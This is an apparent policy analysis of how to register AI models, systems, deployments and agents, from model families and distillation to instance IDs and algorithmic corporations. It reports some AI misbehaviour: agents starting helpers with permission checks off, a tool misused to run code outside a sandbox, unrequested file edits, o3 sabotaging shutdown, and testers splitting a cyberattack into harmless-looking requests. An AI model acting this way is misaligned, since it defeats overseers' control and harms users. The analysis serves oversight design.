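Under the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024, a developer could add new versions to an existing model family, much as American drug regulators let one registration cover several strengths of the same medicine. The developer would file full details only if a version exceeded the family's previous maximum by a set percentage, for example 20%, in size, training compute, amount of data or a specific dangerous capability. For any other version, it would report just the name. The July version raises Wren's total compute by 5% to 2.1×10^26, so the developer would report only its name. The November version raises the total to 2.9×10^26, 38% above July, and would need a full submission.

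Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports proposed by the US Commerce Department in September 2024 would put constant pressure on companies while revealing little more. Entries updated once a year or less would become outdated. The twice-yearly check would also catch changes that create no new version, such as weaker security around an old model. Because models of the same size and compute become more capable as methods improve, model families would also have an age limit, which the proposal gives as two years in one place and three in another.

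A developer could game this scheme by putting every model into one family. To discourage this, the proposal requires all members to share the same security measures and the same open or closed status, and it applies any requirement triggered by one member to all of them. If the November version crossed a threshold for tighter cybersecurity, Larkfield would have to protect its March weights equally well, which gives it a reason to keep unlike models in separate families. If each name-only version raises the baseline, a developer could also add 15% three times, for a total increase of 52%, without ever filing full details. Measuring each increase from the last full entry would prevent this, as it would with chains of modifiers.

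The table applies the rules to the Wren examples, assuming that no dangerous capability jumps between versions.

| Change to Wren | EU guidelines | New York's report | Family proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield adds 1×10^25 (July) | Same model | Depends on Larkfield's framework | Name only |
| Larkfield adds 8×10^25 (November) | Same model | Depends on Larkfield's framework | Full details |
| An outside company adds 8×10^25 | New model, and the company notifies | Apparently none | Apparently a new entry, since the total exceeds the suggested 10^26 threshold |
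| Three companies add 5×10^25 each, in turn | Apparently no new provider, if they know Wren's compute | Apparently none | Apparently a new entry for each, for the same reason |

### Distillation

All these rules depend on a new model starting from an old one's weights. In distillation, a developer instead has a strong model, the teacher, produce large amounts of text, and trains another model, the student, to imitate that text. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability without inheriting any of its weights.

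Suppose a company uses Wren to generate a trillion tokens, then trains a 30-billion-parameter student model on 10 trillion tokens that include them. Training the student takes about 1.8×10^24 operations by the guidelines' formula. Generating the text takes about another 8×10^23, because producing a token requires roughly a third as much compute as training on one. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate text that is not publicly available, even if the company later discards the text, but it does not count the 2×10^26 operations used to train Wren. The student's total is therefore 2.6×10^24, about a quarter of the notification threshold.

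The answer is less certain if Larkfield made the student model itself. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a model, and it treats a provider's later development as part of the same lifecycle. Larkfield could therefore reasonably put its own student in Wren's file, even though an identical student made by an outsider would look like an unrelated model.

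The first version of New York's law dealt with this problem by also covering models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million (*New York's RAISE Act*, Mondaq). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that version, and the new definitions do not mention distillation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the amendment as bringing some key definitions into line with California's, so the clause may have been dropped simply to match California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that efficiency gains could produce riskier models below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and notes that a state department must report every year from 2027 on whether the thresholds need updating.

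A registry could ask each developer to name any model whose outputs made up a substantial part of its training data. An honest developer could answer easily, but the answer would be much harder to check than descent through weights, because there are no shared weights to compare and similar writing is weak evidence. The best evidence would probably be in the teacher model's access logs, since a customer who wants a trillion tokens from Wren has to request them from Larkfield. There are no such logs for open-weight teachers, which anyone can run privately.

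### What an audit of one version supports about the next

Some audit findings carry over to later versions because they concern the past. If an auditor established in March that Wren's pre-training data included stolen medical records, that is also true of the November version, which descends from the same run. Findings about the compute used in the original run also carry over, and findings about the network's basic design usually do.

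Findings about behaviour are less likely to hold for later versions. Further training aimed at better coding may also make a model better at finding security flaws, or less likely to refuse a harmful request. Readers can't tell this from the version number. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, although its name suggests a modest update. A reassuring cybersecurity audit of an earlier model would have been a poor basis for decisions about this one.

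An auditor doesn't have to start from scratch with each version, though. Suppose the July version gave harmful help in fewer than 1% of cases on a certain kind of request. If the auditor draws 300 fresh requests of that kind at random and the November version refuses them all, the auditor can say with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is also below 1%. This test takes a day, but it covers only dangers the auditor already knew to test for. A new ability needs a new test, and to choose one the auditor needs to know roughly what the extra training was for, which a name-only entry would not include. Each version's entry should therefore state the purpose of the added training and show which tests the auditor ran on that version and which results come from an earlier one.

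### Burden and traceability

The Commission and McKernon and colleagues defend coarse rules by arguing that a filing for every change would burden companies. McKernon and colleagues add that it would also burden the registry's staff. This argument is persuasive for full entries, which describe data, evaluations and safeguards. It is much weaker for a short entry that gives a version's name, release date, parent, added compute and hashes, because a competent developer has all of this on release day. Larkfield would file six short entries a year and perhaps two full ones. Without the short entries, an official investigating the deleted database could learn from the registry that the agent ran on Wren, but would have to ask Larkfield which version.

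The burden argument is strongest for small derivatives, such as customers' adapters, which are so numerous that they would overwhelm even a register of short entries. A more practical rule would have hosts keep a list of these derivatives and the models they were built from, and hand it over on request. The registry would then need full details only from those whose changes since the last full entry passed a compute or capability threshold.

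A developer should file a short entry for its own model when it changes the weights in service. If only a new product name required an entry, Larkfield could replace the weights behind "Wren July" without announcing it, and the registry would still show the old version.

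## Registering complete systems

Larkfield edits its coding agent's prompts and filters every month without changing Wren's weights, so a register of model versions would not record these edits. A register of systems would list the coding agent, with Wren as one of several components.

### What a system entry contains

The table shows what Larkfield might file. Inference means running a trained model, and inference limits cap how much computing the agent may use on a task.

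| Component | Entry for Larkfield's coding agent |
|---|---|
| Models | The July version of Wren in 8-bit format, with its hashes |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions, including rules for parts that software fills in, such as the date |
| Tools and permissions | File editing, web search and a command line, and which actions need the user's approval |
| Scaffolding | The version of the program that plans steps, keeps notes and starts extra copies of the agent |
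| Filters | The rules and models that screen inputs and outputs, with their thresholds |
| Routing | Which requests go to Wren and which to a cheaper model |
| Inference limits | The maximum length of reasoning, number of parallel attempts and time per task |

A filter is often itself a trained model, called a classifier, and then the entry needs to list its version and hashes. The entry also has to state what happens when a filter triggers, because the system may refuse the request, end the conversation or hand over to another model. It needs to record permissions too, because two agents can run identical code and differ only in a setting that controls whether they ask before deleting a database.

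### How much the other components matter

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 run on identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products reports how those weights performed with different components around them.

| Component changed | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages; share of replies that did not help | 94.67% with no prompt, 99.53% with the prompt from the claude.ai chat service |
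| Tools | Chartography, 100 chart-reading tasks, average of five runs | 42.6% without tools, 86.2% with image cropping and a place to run code |
| Inference budget | CursorBench, coding tasks that the company Cursor ran in its own agent software | 68.0% at medium effort, 73.4% at maximum |
| Safeguards | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 command-line tasks, 10 or 15 trials each | 55.8% with Fable's safeguards, 60.9% with Mythos's looser ones |

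The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%. (Anthropic grades strictly, and some of the replies it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail.) The prompt also changed how the model ranked against Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies less often than Opus 5 with no prompt (94.67% to 96.34%), but more often on claude.ai (99.53% to 98.54%). An official who compared the two models using a register of versions would therefore get the order wrong for one of the two settings.

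The safeguards result is less certain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is only about twice its standard error. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity filters triggering on unrelated tasks.

A bigger inference budget does not always improve performance. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 coding tasks taken from real open-source projects, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher settings it more often made small changes to files outside the task, which the graders count as failures. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 research project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks, found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons.

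Anthropic also varied the scaffolding on 166 tasks in which the model had to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. A team of five agents that could message one another reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed. A lead agent that could start any number of helpers finished with the highest score. Both setups used more tokens than the single agent to reach a given score.

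Nearly all these figures come from the developer's own tests, and most concern capability more than danger. But the differences they show are often larger than those between successive models. On Chartography, tools added 43.6 points, while moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 added six points without tools and two with them.

### One product with several models, and one model in two products

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a product made of several models. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router's choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and any explicit request to think hard. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller version of each model takes over. A registry entry for this product would need to list at least four models and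 the router.

OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. So the same question could go to a different model a week later, even if none of the models had changed. A register of versions would list all four models but could not show which one was likely to answer a given question.

Anthropic does the reverse, offering one model as two products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also gives the safeguards as the only difference. Anthropic described the 5.1 pair more exactly, as having "identical model weights". Only comparing hashes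 would show whether the 5.2 weight files match bit for bit. A register of versions would have one entry for both products, so an official could not tell from it how many customers had the looser safeguards.

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the first Fable's safeguards routed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 had got worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

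Even when handovers between models are rare, a long task can easily include one. In Anthropic's program-rebuilding tests, a fallback model completed under 1% of all turns, but 72% of runs contained at least one such turn. Most of the results attributed to Fable 5.1 therefore came from two models.

### How existing schemes record systems

The EU's database for high-risk AI systems is the closest thing in law to a register of systems, and it covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, providers enter most of the data, and public bodies that use a system fill in their own section. Most entries are public, with exceptions such as a restricted section for policing and migration.

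Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the registration fields as they stood before this year's amendments. They include the provider's contact details, the system's trade name, a reference for tracing it, its intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and whether it is still on the market. None is specifically for the model version, prompt or filters. If a recruitment firm built an applicant-screening product on Wren, the public could learn what the product was for but probably not which version of Wren it used. Under the AI Act, that detail belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps and shows to authorities on request.

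The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect in July. According to the European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products. The database will probably have few entries before those dates. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that the Commission proposed to end registration for systems that have a listed use but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the final law keeps the duty to register them but simplifies the information required.

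Under the same regulation, a system's legality also depends on its safeguards. The regulation bans systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safety measures. It gives safe prompt design, output controls and content filters as examples. Two image generators with the same weights could therefore have different legal status, one lawful and the other banned, and a register of models could not show the difference.

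The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, keeps the model as its unit but also covers parts of the system. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate their most advanced models with scaffolding and tools like those that real users will have, and to account for what a capable misuser could get the model to do. Their report to the Commission includes the system prompt, and they must update the report if new tools, more inference compute or new integrations seriously undermine its conclusions. If Larkfield signed the code, the Commission's file on Wren would include a partial description of Larkfield's systems.

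Engineers use a more detailed format, the bill of materials, which lists every component in a product. Software companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a faulty library. Two common formats now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added an AI profile in 2024. A list for the coding agent would name Wren, the classifiers and the planning program, and record each component's hash and the dependencies between components. If somebody found a flaw in a widely used planning library, an official could search such lists for every registered agent that contained the library.

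However, a parts list does not fully describe how a system works. It can show that the coding agent includes a filter without showing that Larkfield raised the filter's threshold last week. Those early versions of the formats also have no dedicated fields for system prompts or permissions. Companies can put them in general-purpose fields, but a registry would have to prescribe how so that it could compare the entries.

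### Apple's log of server software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute links a public record to the software that is actually running. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed it for privacy, so that outsiders could check its promise not to keep users' data. It works in five steps:

1. Apple builds a software image for its servers and computes hashes of the code.
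2. Apple adds the hashes to a public log, which allows additions but no edits or deletions. It also publishes the images so that researchers can inspect them and run them on their own Macs.
3. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software it loads and signs an attestation.
4. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the signature and confirms that the measurements appear in the log.
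5. If they do, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. If they don't, the device refuses to use that server.

Before every request, the user's device checks that the image running on Apple's server has been logged, and it refuses to send data if the image has not. Apple therefore cannot receive users' data on an unlogged image for even an hour, and the check needs no inspector.

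The log shows which software ran, but someone still has to study the image to learn what that software does. Apple also makes the chips, the servers and the devices that do the checking, so users have to trust it for all three. Larkfield's customers, by contrast, reach Wren through web browsers and their own programs, which do not normally check attestations, so Larkfield would have to persuade them to install software that does.

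Larkfield could also keep one approved image running for a year and send a new system prompt with each request. The prompt would count as data, so the log would not show it. A registry that copied Apple's design would have to require that the measured image include prompts, filter settings and permissions.

### Comparing the tested system with the running one

With a system entry, an auditor can compare the configuration that evaluators tested with the one in service. At present this is hard even with a careful developer. Anthropic states which configuration it used for each test, and the name "Fable 5.1" covers at least four of them:

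- the model on its own, with no system prompt;
- the model with a "near-final" claude.ai prompt, but without the real-time monitoring used in production;
- the model with safety classifiers and one fallback model;
- the model with safety classifiers and two fallback models, one for cybersecurity and one for biology and AI research.

If each configuration had its own entry, testers could cite the entry for the one they tested. The auditor could then list how it differs from the live product and ask for new tests where the differences matter. Prompts are easier to compare than weights because a person can read two versions and see what changed. Testing the whole system can also reveal effects that component tests miss. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks switched on, behaviour was slightly worse on several measures because the fallback models were less well aligned.

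### Frequent changes, secret prompts and customers' own systems

Systems change much faster than models. Larkfield edits each of its four products monthly, which makes 48 changes a year, and real companies probably make many more. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after launch, and the revision note already referred to the "initial version" of one safeguard. Companies also run experiments in which some users get a new configuration while others keep the old one. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 this way before its release, so two people using the same product on the same day could have been using different systems.

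Automatic logging, as at Apple, could handle this volume, but a continuously trained router has no fixed state to log. The AI Act partly addresses this problem for high-risk systems that keep learning in use by not requiring a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. A registry could similarly let a company file limits on its router, such as never sending a conversation about self-harm to the smallest model, and require daily snapshots as evidence that the company has kept to them.

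Confidentiality is a harder problem for filters than for prompts, because an attacker who knows a filter's thresholds can work around them. Many companies treat their prompts as trade secrets, though Anthropic has published the main prompts for claude.ai since 2024. A registry could store only a hash of each prompt, computed with some random data added so that nobody could confirm a guess, while the developer kept the text for inspectors. But officials cannot search hashes for, say, every agent that may run commands without asking for approval, so at least the tools and permissions should be registered in readable form.

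The most serious gap is in systems that customers assemble. Larkfield supplies Wren through its programming interface with no system prompt, and each of its 5,000 business customers adds its own instructions, tools and scaffolding. Larkfield can register only what it supplies. Customers could file their own entries, but some combinations would not appear in any of them. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1 and never succeeded with that model alone. In four sessions, the testers did get one by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so the added danger was probably small. But no entry for either model's product would have described the system the testers built.

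An agent can also alter its own configuration while it runs. Anthropic's internal monitoring found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with permission checks switched off. During those sessions, a registry entry listing the permissions Anthropic had set would have been wrong.

### Registering only safety-relevant components

A developer might reply that most of these changes are trivial, such as a new greeting or a faster search index, and that only safety-relevant components need an entry. This rule would keep the register short, and it would work well for components that are obviously safety-relevant, such as a cybersecurity classifier.

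It does less well with components whose importance becomes clear only in use. In a test of academic knowledge, Anthropic gave a model a tool for fetching web pages. Internal testing then showed that, if the tool accepted any address, a model could send its own code through public websites, run it outside its isolated test environment and make arbitrary web requests. Anthropic restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Before that discovery, a reasonable engineer could have left the tool off a list of safety-relevant components. Similarly, raising the effort setting, which looks like a way to control costs, led Fable 5.1 to edit more files on FrontierCode that nobody had asked it to change.

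The developer could instead test every change and register only those that affect safety scores. Larkfield would need to send about 4,700 test requests to each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful replies from 0.5% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Automated graders can score that many replies, but a set of harmful questions would not have exposed the problem with the web tool.

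The reply is more convincing as a rule about which changes need review. Larkfield's software could log every change automatically, at little cost, and officials would read the log only when they had a reason. New tools, wider permissions, weaker filters, different fallback models and higher inference limits would need a written explanation and fresh tests. Under this rule, the prompt that Larkfield rewrote on 6 August might be logged but not reviewed, but both versions would still exist when the customer's database disappeared three days later.

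## Registering deployments and running agents

A system entry describes how a product works, but not who uses it or what for. Suppose a bank and a shoe shop both run Larkfield's customer-service agent with identical settings, which let it look up and change customer records. Those records hold delivery addresses at the shop and credit limits at the bank. A register of deployments would have separate entries for the bank and the shop. A register of instances would also identify each running session, including one in which the bank's agent raised a customer's credit limit by mistake.

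### China's register of services

China registers AI at the level of the service. The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), sets the rules in its 2023 Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider has to file if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

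A local government guide, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains the procedure in Guangzhou. The provider carries out a security assessment and files through the provincial internet regulator, which passes the filing up to the CAC. The provider also files its algorithm separately, giving the service's form and field of use, the algorithm type, a security self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement. Hadfield mentions a 2024 Chinese draft standard under which a model must answer a set percentage of test questions correctly, which would make the scheme closer to a licence than to plain registration.

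Many products call a model that another company has already filed, and these need only a lighter registration with the local office. If Larkfield offered its chat assistant to the Chinese public, it would file the assistant with the CAC, and a travel company whose app sent questions to Wren would register the app locally. The app would also have to display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Customers could then trace the app to the service behind it, which most users of AI products elsewhere cannot do.

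By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or features built on them, according to the latest totals in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Total registrations therefore more than doubled in ten months, and new registrations outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133 in September and October.

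The public sees little of what providers submit. According to DataGuidance's *China*, the list the CAC first published in April 2024 gave the model name, filing organisation, territory and registration number. A reader can confirm that a service is registered and who filed it, but can't see what the security assessment found.

The entries also seem to change rarely. The CAC's notice records one changed filing in two months, among more than a thousand services. Companies revise their products far more often than that, so most revisions probably don't affect the filing. Adding new devices evidently can affect it. A November headline listed in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple completed a filing to add its tablets and laptops to the Apple Intelligence service. A register of models would not need to record this change if the models stayed the same.

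### What counts as one deployment

One entry can represent almost any amount of use. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the chatbot Doubao has more than 382 million monthly users. A start-up's chatbot with a few hundred users also counts as one service, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

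American federal agencies have had trouble agreeing on what to count as an AI "use case". An agency that buys one chatbot for 40 offices could reasonably report one use case or 40. Agencies have had to compile inventories of their use cases since an executive order of December 2020. In a December 2023 review of 23 agencies, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of those 20 had submitted some incomplete or inaccurate data. In a 2025 review of 11 agencies, the same office found that reported uses had risen from 571 to 1,110 in a year, and uses of generative AI from 32 to 282. These totals don't show how much of the increase comes from new use and how much from better reporting.

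Defining a deployment by its stated use helps only if officials specify how broadly a company may describe that use. The bank could file a single entry for "customer service", or separate entries for card complaints, loan applications and fraud reports. A standard list of purposes would make its entries comparable with other banks' entries, though companies would still disagree about borderline cases.

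The entry can be short. Peking University's form for AI projects on its campus, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), records who is responsible, what the project does, and whether it involves areas such as medicine, finance or critical infrastructure. It also records whether the software runs on campus servers or on a cloud service in China or abroad, who can use it, whether users include minors, and whether the project expects fewer than 100 users, up to 1,000, or more. If the project builds on an existing model, the form includes that model's name and filing number. A university department could fill this in within an hour, and an official would learn much more from the answers than from the four items on the CAC's first public list.

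### Deployment inside the developer

The Peking University form includes projects that only their developers use, which China's national register leaves out. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explain in *平衡与发展*, a law firm's commentary, that regulators added this exemption after public comments on a stricter draft. They believe it greatly reduced the burden on research and reassured companies that wanted to use AI to make their own staff more efficient.

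That makes sense for an accounting firm that drafts letters with a chatbot, but much less for a frontier developer. Suppose Larkfield finishes training its November version in September and spends two months using it to write code for the next model. The agents can read Larkfield's source code and start jobs on its training computers, and outside evaluators may not have finished their tests. If a registry requires an entry only on public release, officials will first hear of this version in November, and an agent that switches off its own monitoring in October will do so in an unregistered deployment.

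California's frontier AI law partly covers this period by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries give the developer's view of the risk, but they do not list which versions are running inside the company or what those versions can access.

Hadfield leaves open whether a registry should cover purely internal use, such as a business running a downloaded model for its own work, and thinks the answer depends on the risks. A registry could sensibly exempt ordinary businesses but require frontier developers to file when they first give a new version access to source code, training computers or model weights. Under that rule, Larkfield would have filed in September, with perhaps one page on the agents' permissions and who supervises them. An inspector would have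 to check the filing inside the company, because nobody outside deals with these agents.

### An ID for each running session

A deployment entry covers every session of a service, but sessions can behave very differently. One user may give the agent unusual instructions, or an attacker may hijack it through text hidden on a web page. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance its own ID. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history as well as to information about its type.

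Chan and colleagues define an instance by a context window and an initial user, which in practice is roughly one chat session. Its ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any information attached to it. In their basic design, the identifier joins a code for the system to a code for the session. One of the bank's sessions might have the identifier "wren-support-july:7f3a91". They suggest starting with three attributes: the system's published documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

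A deployer needs rules for when to issue a new ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that a session keep its ID when a user closes and reopens it, since its earlier history still affects what it does. If the user asks for a different reply and continues from both versions, each branch would get an ID that points back to the original. A fine-tuned model would get a new system code linked to the old one. The system code should also change if the company replaces the underlying model, so that an investigator could tell from the ID alone which model was running.

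The links between instances matter most when agents start other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates helper agents with several AI companies. The telephone company records each helper's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the helpers to the original agent and, with a warrant, to its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do the same by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time.

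All of this relies on the ID being genuine. The paper describes three attacks and existing technology that could help against each.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Changes an ID on its way from the deployer to the recipient | An encrypted connection, as websites already use |
| ID spoofing | Invents an ID and attributes it to a trusted deployer | The deployer's digital signature on every ID |
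| Instance spoofing | Attaches somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and each output |

Even a genuine ID can be wrong. Larkfield might sign an ID that links to documentation for the March version when the July version is running, and only an audit would reveal the mistake. Users can also break the links between instances by copying the text of one session into a new one. The new session would look unrelated to the old one, and the deployer could detect the connection only by comparing the contents of its users' sessions.

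Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, and they think instances without an ID should still be able to use online services. They think the case for IDs is strongest when an agent makes large payments or contacts people. A service could slow down agents that have no ID instead of blocking them.

### Registering agents so that courts can find someone

Hadfield wants to register agents for a different reason. A lawsuit needs a defendant with a legal name and an address where the claimant can deliver the papers. Companies have to register both before they can do business, so a customer with a complaint does not have to track down the shareholders. When an AI agent orders goods, hires people and signs contracts over several days, its trading partners may have no legal name to use in a lawsuit.

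Hadfield illustrates the problem with a test that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed for advanced agents, in which the agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that could do this would commission market research, sign supply contracts, set prices and arrange storage. Even if the user is responsible for all of it, Hadfield points out, a supplier who has dealt only with the agent may not know who the user is.

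The information a registry must contain depends on whom the law holds liable. If the user or the developer is liable for everything an agent does, each agent's entry has to include the name of that person or company. If legislators let agents own property and make contracts in their own right, the entry also has to identify the agent itself and its assets, and the agent would need money or insurance to pay claims. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that the law will give agents these rights, as it did companies, because tracing every transaction back to the individuals behind it is expensive.

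Early private identity schemes exist, and they may work well between businesses that have joined the same one. But they don't help a stranger whom an agent harms, so Hadfield thinks the register must be public. She would also require anyone dealing with an agent to check that it is registered, as employers check that a worker is allowed to work. Honest users would then have a commercial reason to register their agents.

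Unlike Chan and colleagues' instance, the registered agent has to last through thousands of sessions and several changes of model, because a contract may run for years and a lawsuit for longer. That continuity is useful to a court, but an engineer investigating the same agent would still need the session IDs.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that naming a responsible human is necessary but not enough. In its example, a homeowner lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's AI service and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wireless access point. The open-source agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the AI agent that approved the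 connection.

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems of identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity sorts AI agents into units that each pursue a stable, coherent set of goals. It would allow courts to penalise an agent directly, which they think will be necessary because people cannot predict or watch everything their agents do. They compare this to punishing an employee who commits a violent crime at work. The law may hold the employer liable for careless supervision, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the crime.

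Penalties aimed at the wrong unit would not deter. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on. The law should treat them as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second. How it should treat 17 copies of an AI with the same weights but different instructions likewise depends on whether they share goals, which no existing test can determine.

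### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid that question by registering a legal entity instead of any technical object. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. A person forms the A-corp, discloses who owns it, and gives an AI manager its private digital key.
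2. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent inspect network settings without changing them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100.
3. An agent presents its token whenever it deals with somebody. The other party checks the signature against a public key in a national registry, and checks that the action is within the token's limits.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back through the tokens to the A-corp and its owners.

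Any action under a valid token counts as the A-corp's own, even if a helper went rogue. If the A-corp loses a lawsuit, it pays from its own assets. Its owners would normally lose only what they had invested, but courts could reach their personal property if they had used the company to hide fraud or had given it too little money to cover its likely liabilities.

On this account, thick identity then develops without anyone having to measure an agent's goals. Whatever its goals, an agent needs money and computing power, and it holds these through the A-corp. A manager that gives wide powers to an agent with different goals risks losing everything, so it will share control only with agents it trusts. Managers that choose badly will ruin their companies. The surviving A-corps should therefore behave like single agents with consistent goals, which the law can influence through fines and damages.

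Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt this voluntarily. A pedestrian cannot choose which AI-driven vehicle hits them, a dishonest agent can lie about its credentials, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register before taking significant public actions, and require businesses to check that agents are registered. A lighter version would apply only in high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

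### Would the A-corp work?

Arbel and colleagues say that the proposal needs only agents that behave as if they pursue goals, whether or not they feel anything. This answers the objection that it treats software as though it had desires and fears, but leaves open whether losing assets would change how an agent behaves. A helper agent that exists for 30 seconds, for example, has little reason to protect assets it will never use. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". These results show that wording affects a model's resistance to shutdown, but not that a model would drive more carefully because its company might have to pay damages.

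A badly aligned AI could also behave well while it built up an A-corp's wealth, then turn on people once it was strong enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could see and confiscate wealth held this way, that a lawful route to resources makes crime less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to stop one that threatened the legal order. All three replies depend on the authorities or the other A-corps acting in time. Selection among companies also works by letting bad ones fail, so it is a poor safeguard against an accident that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

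On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the same three scholars, reports that such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter, carry "Automatizada" in its name, and be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. The bill does not provide for an agent registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might be unable to find out which company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. The three scholars respond that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least identify them. That is a good answer to the danger of anonymous agents, but identified AI companies could still become too powerful.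 *How to Count AIs* relies on taxes, limits on where AI may operate, and voters' continued control over both to address that danger.

Owners could also undermine the scheme by forming a new A-corp for every risky job and taking out the profits before a claim arrives. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and minimum funding to discourage this, so the deterrent effect depends largely on how high legislators set them.

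The thin identity part of the proposal looks much sounder than the rest. Disclosed owners, signed permissions and a public list of keys would help a victim even if agents did not respond to fines at all, and a legislature could require them without creating a new kind of company. But neither part would let an engineer identify what was running, because an A-corp can replace every model, prompt and filter it uses without changing its registry entry.

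### Standards for agent identity

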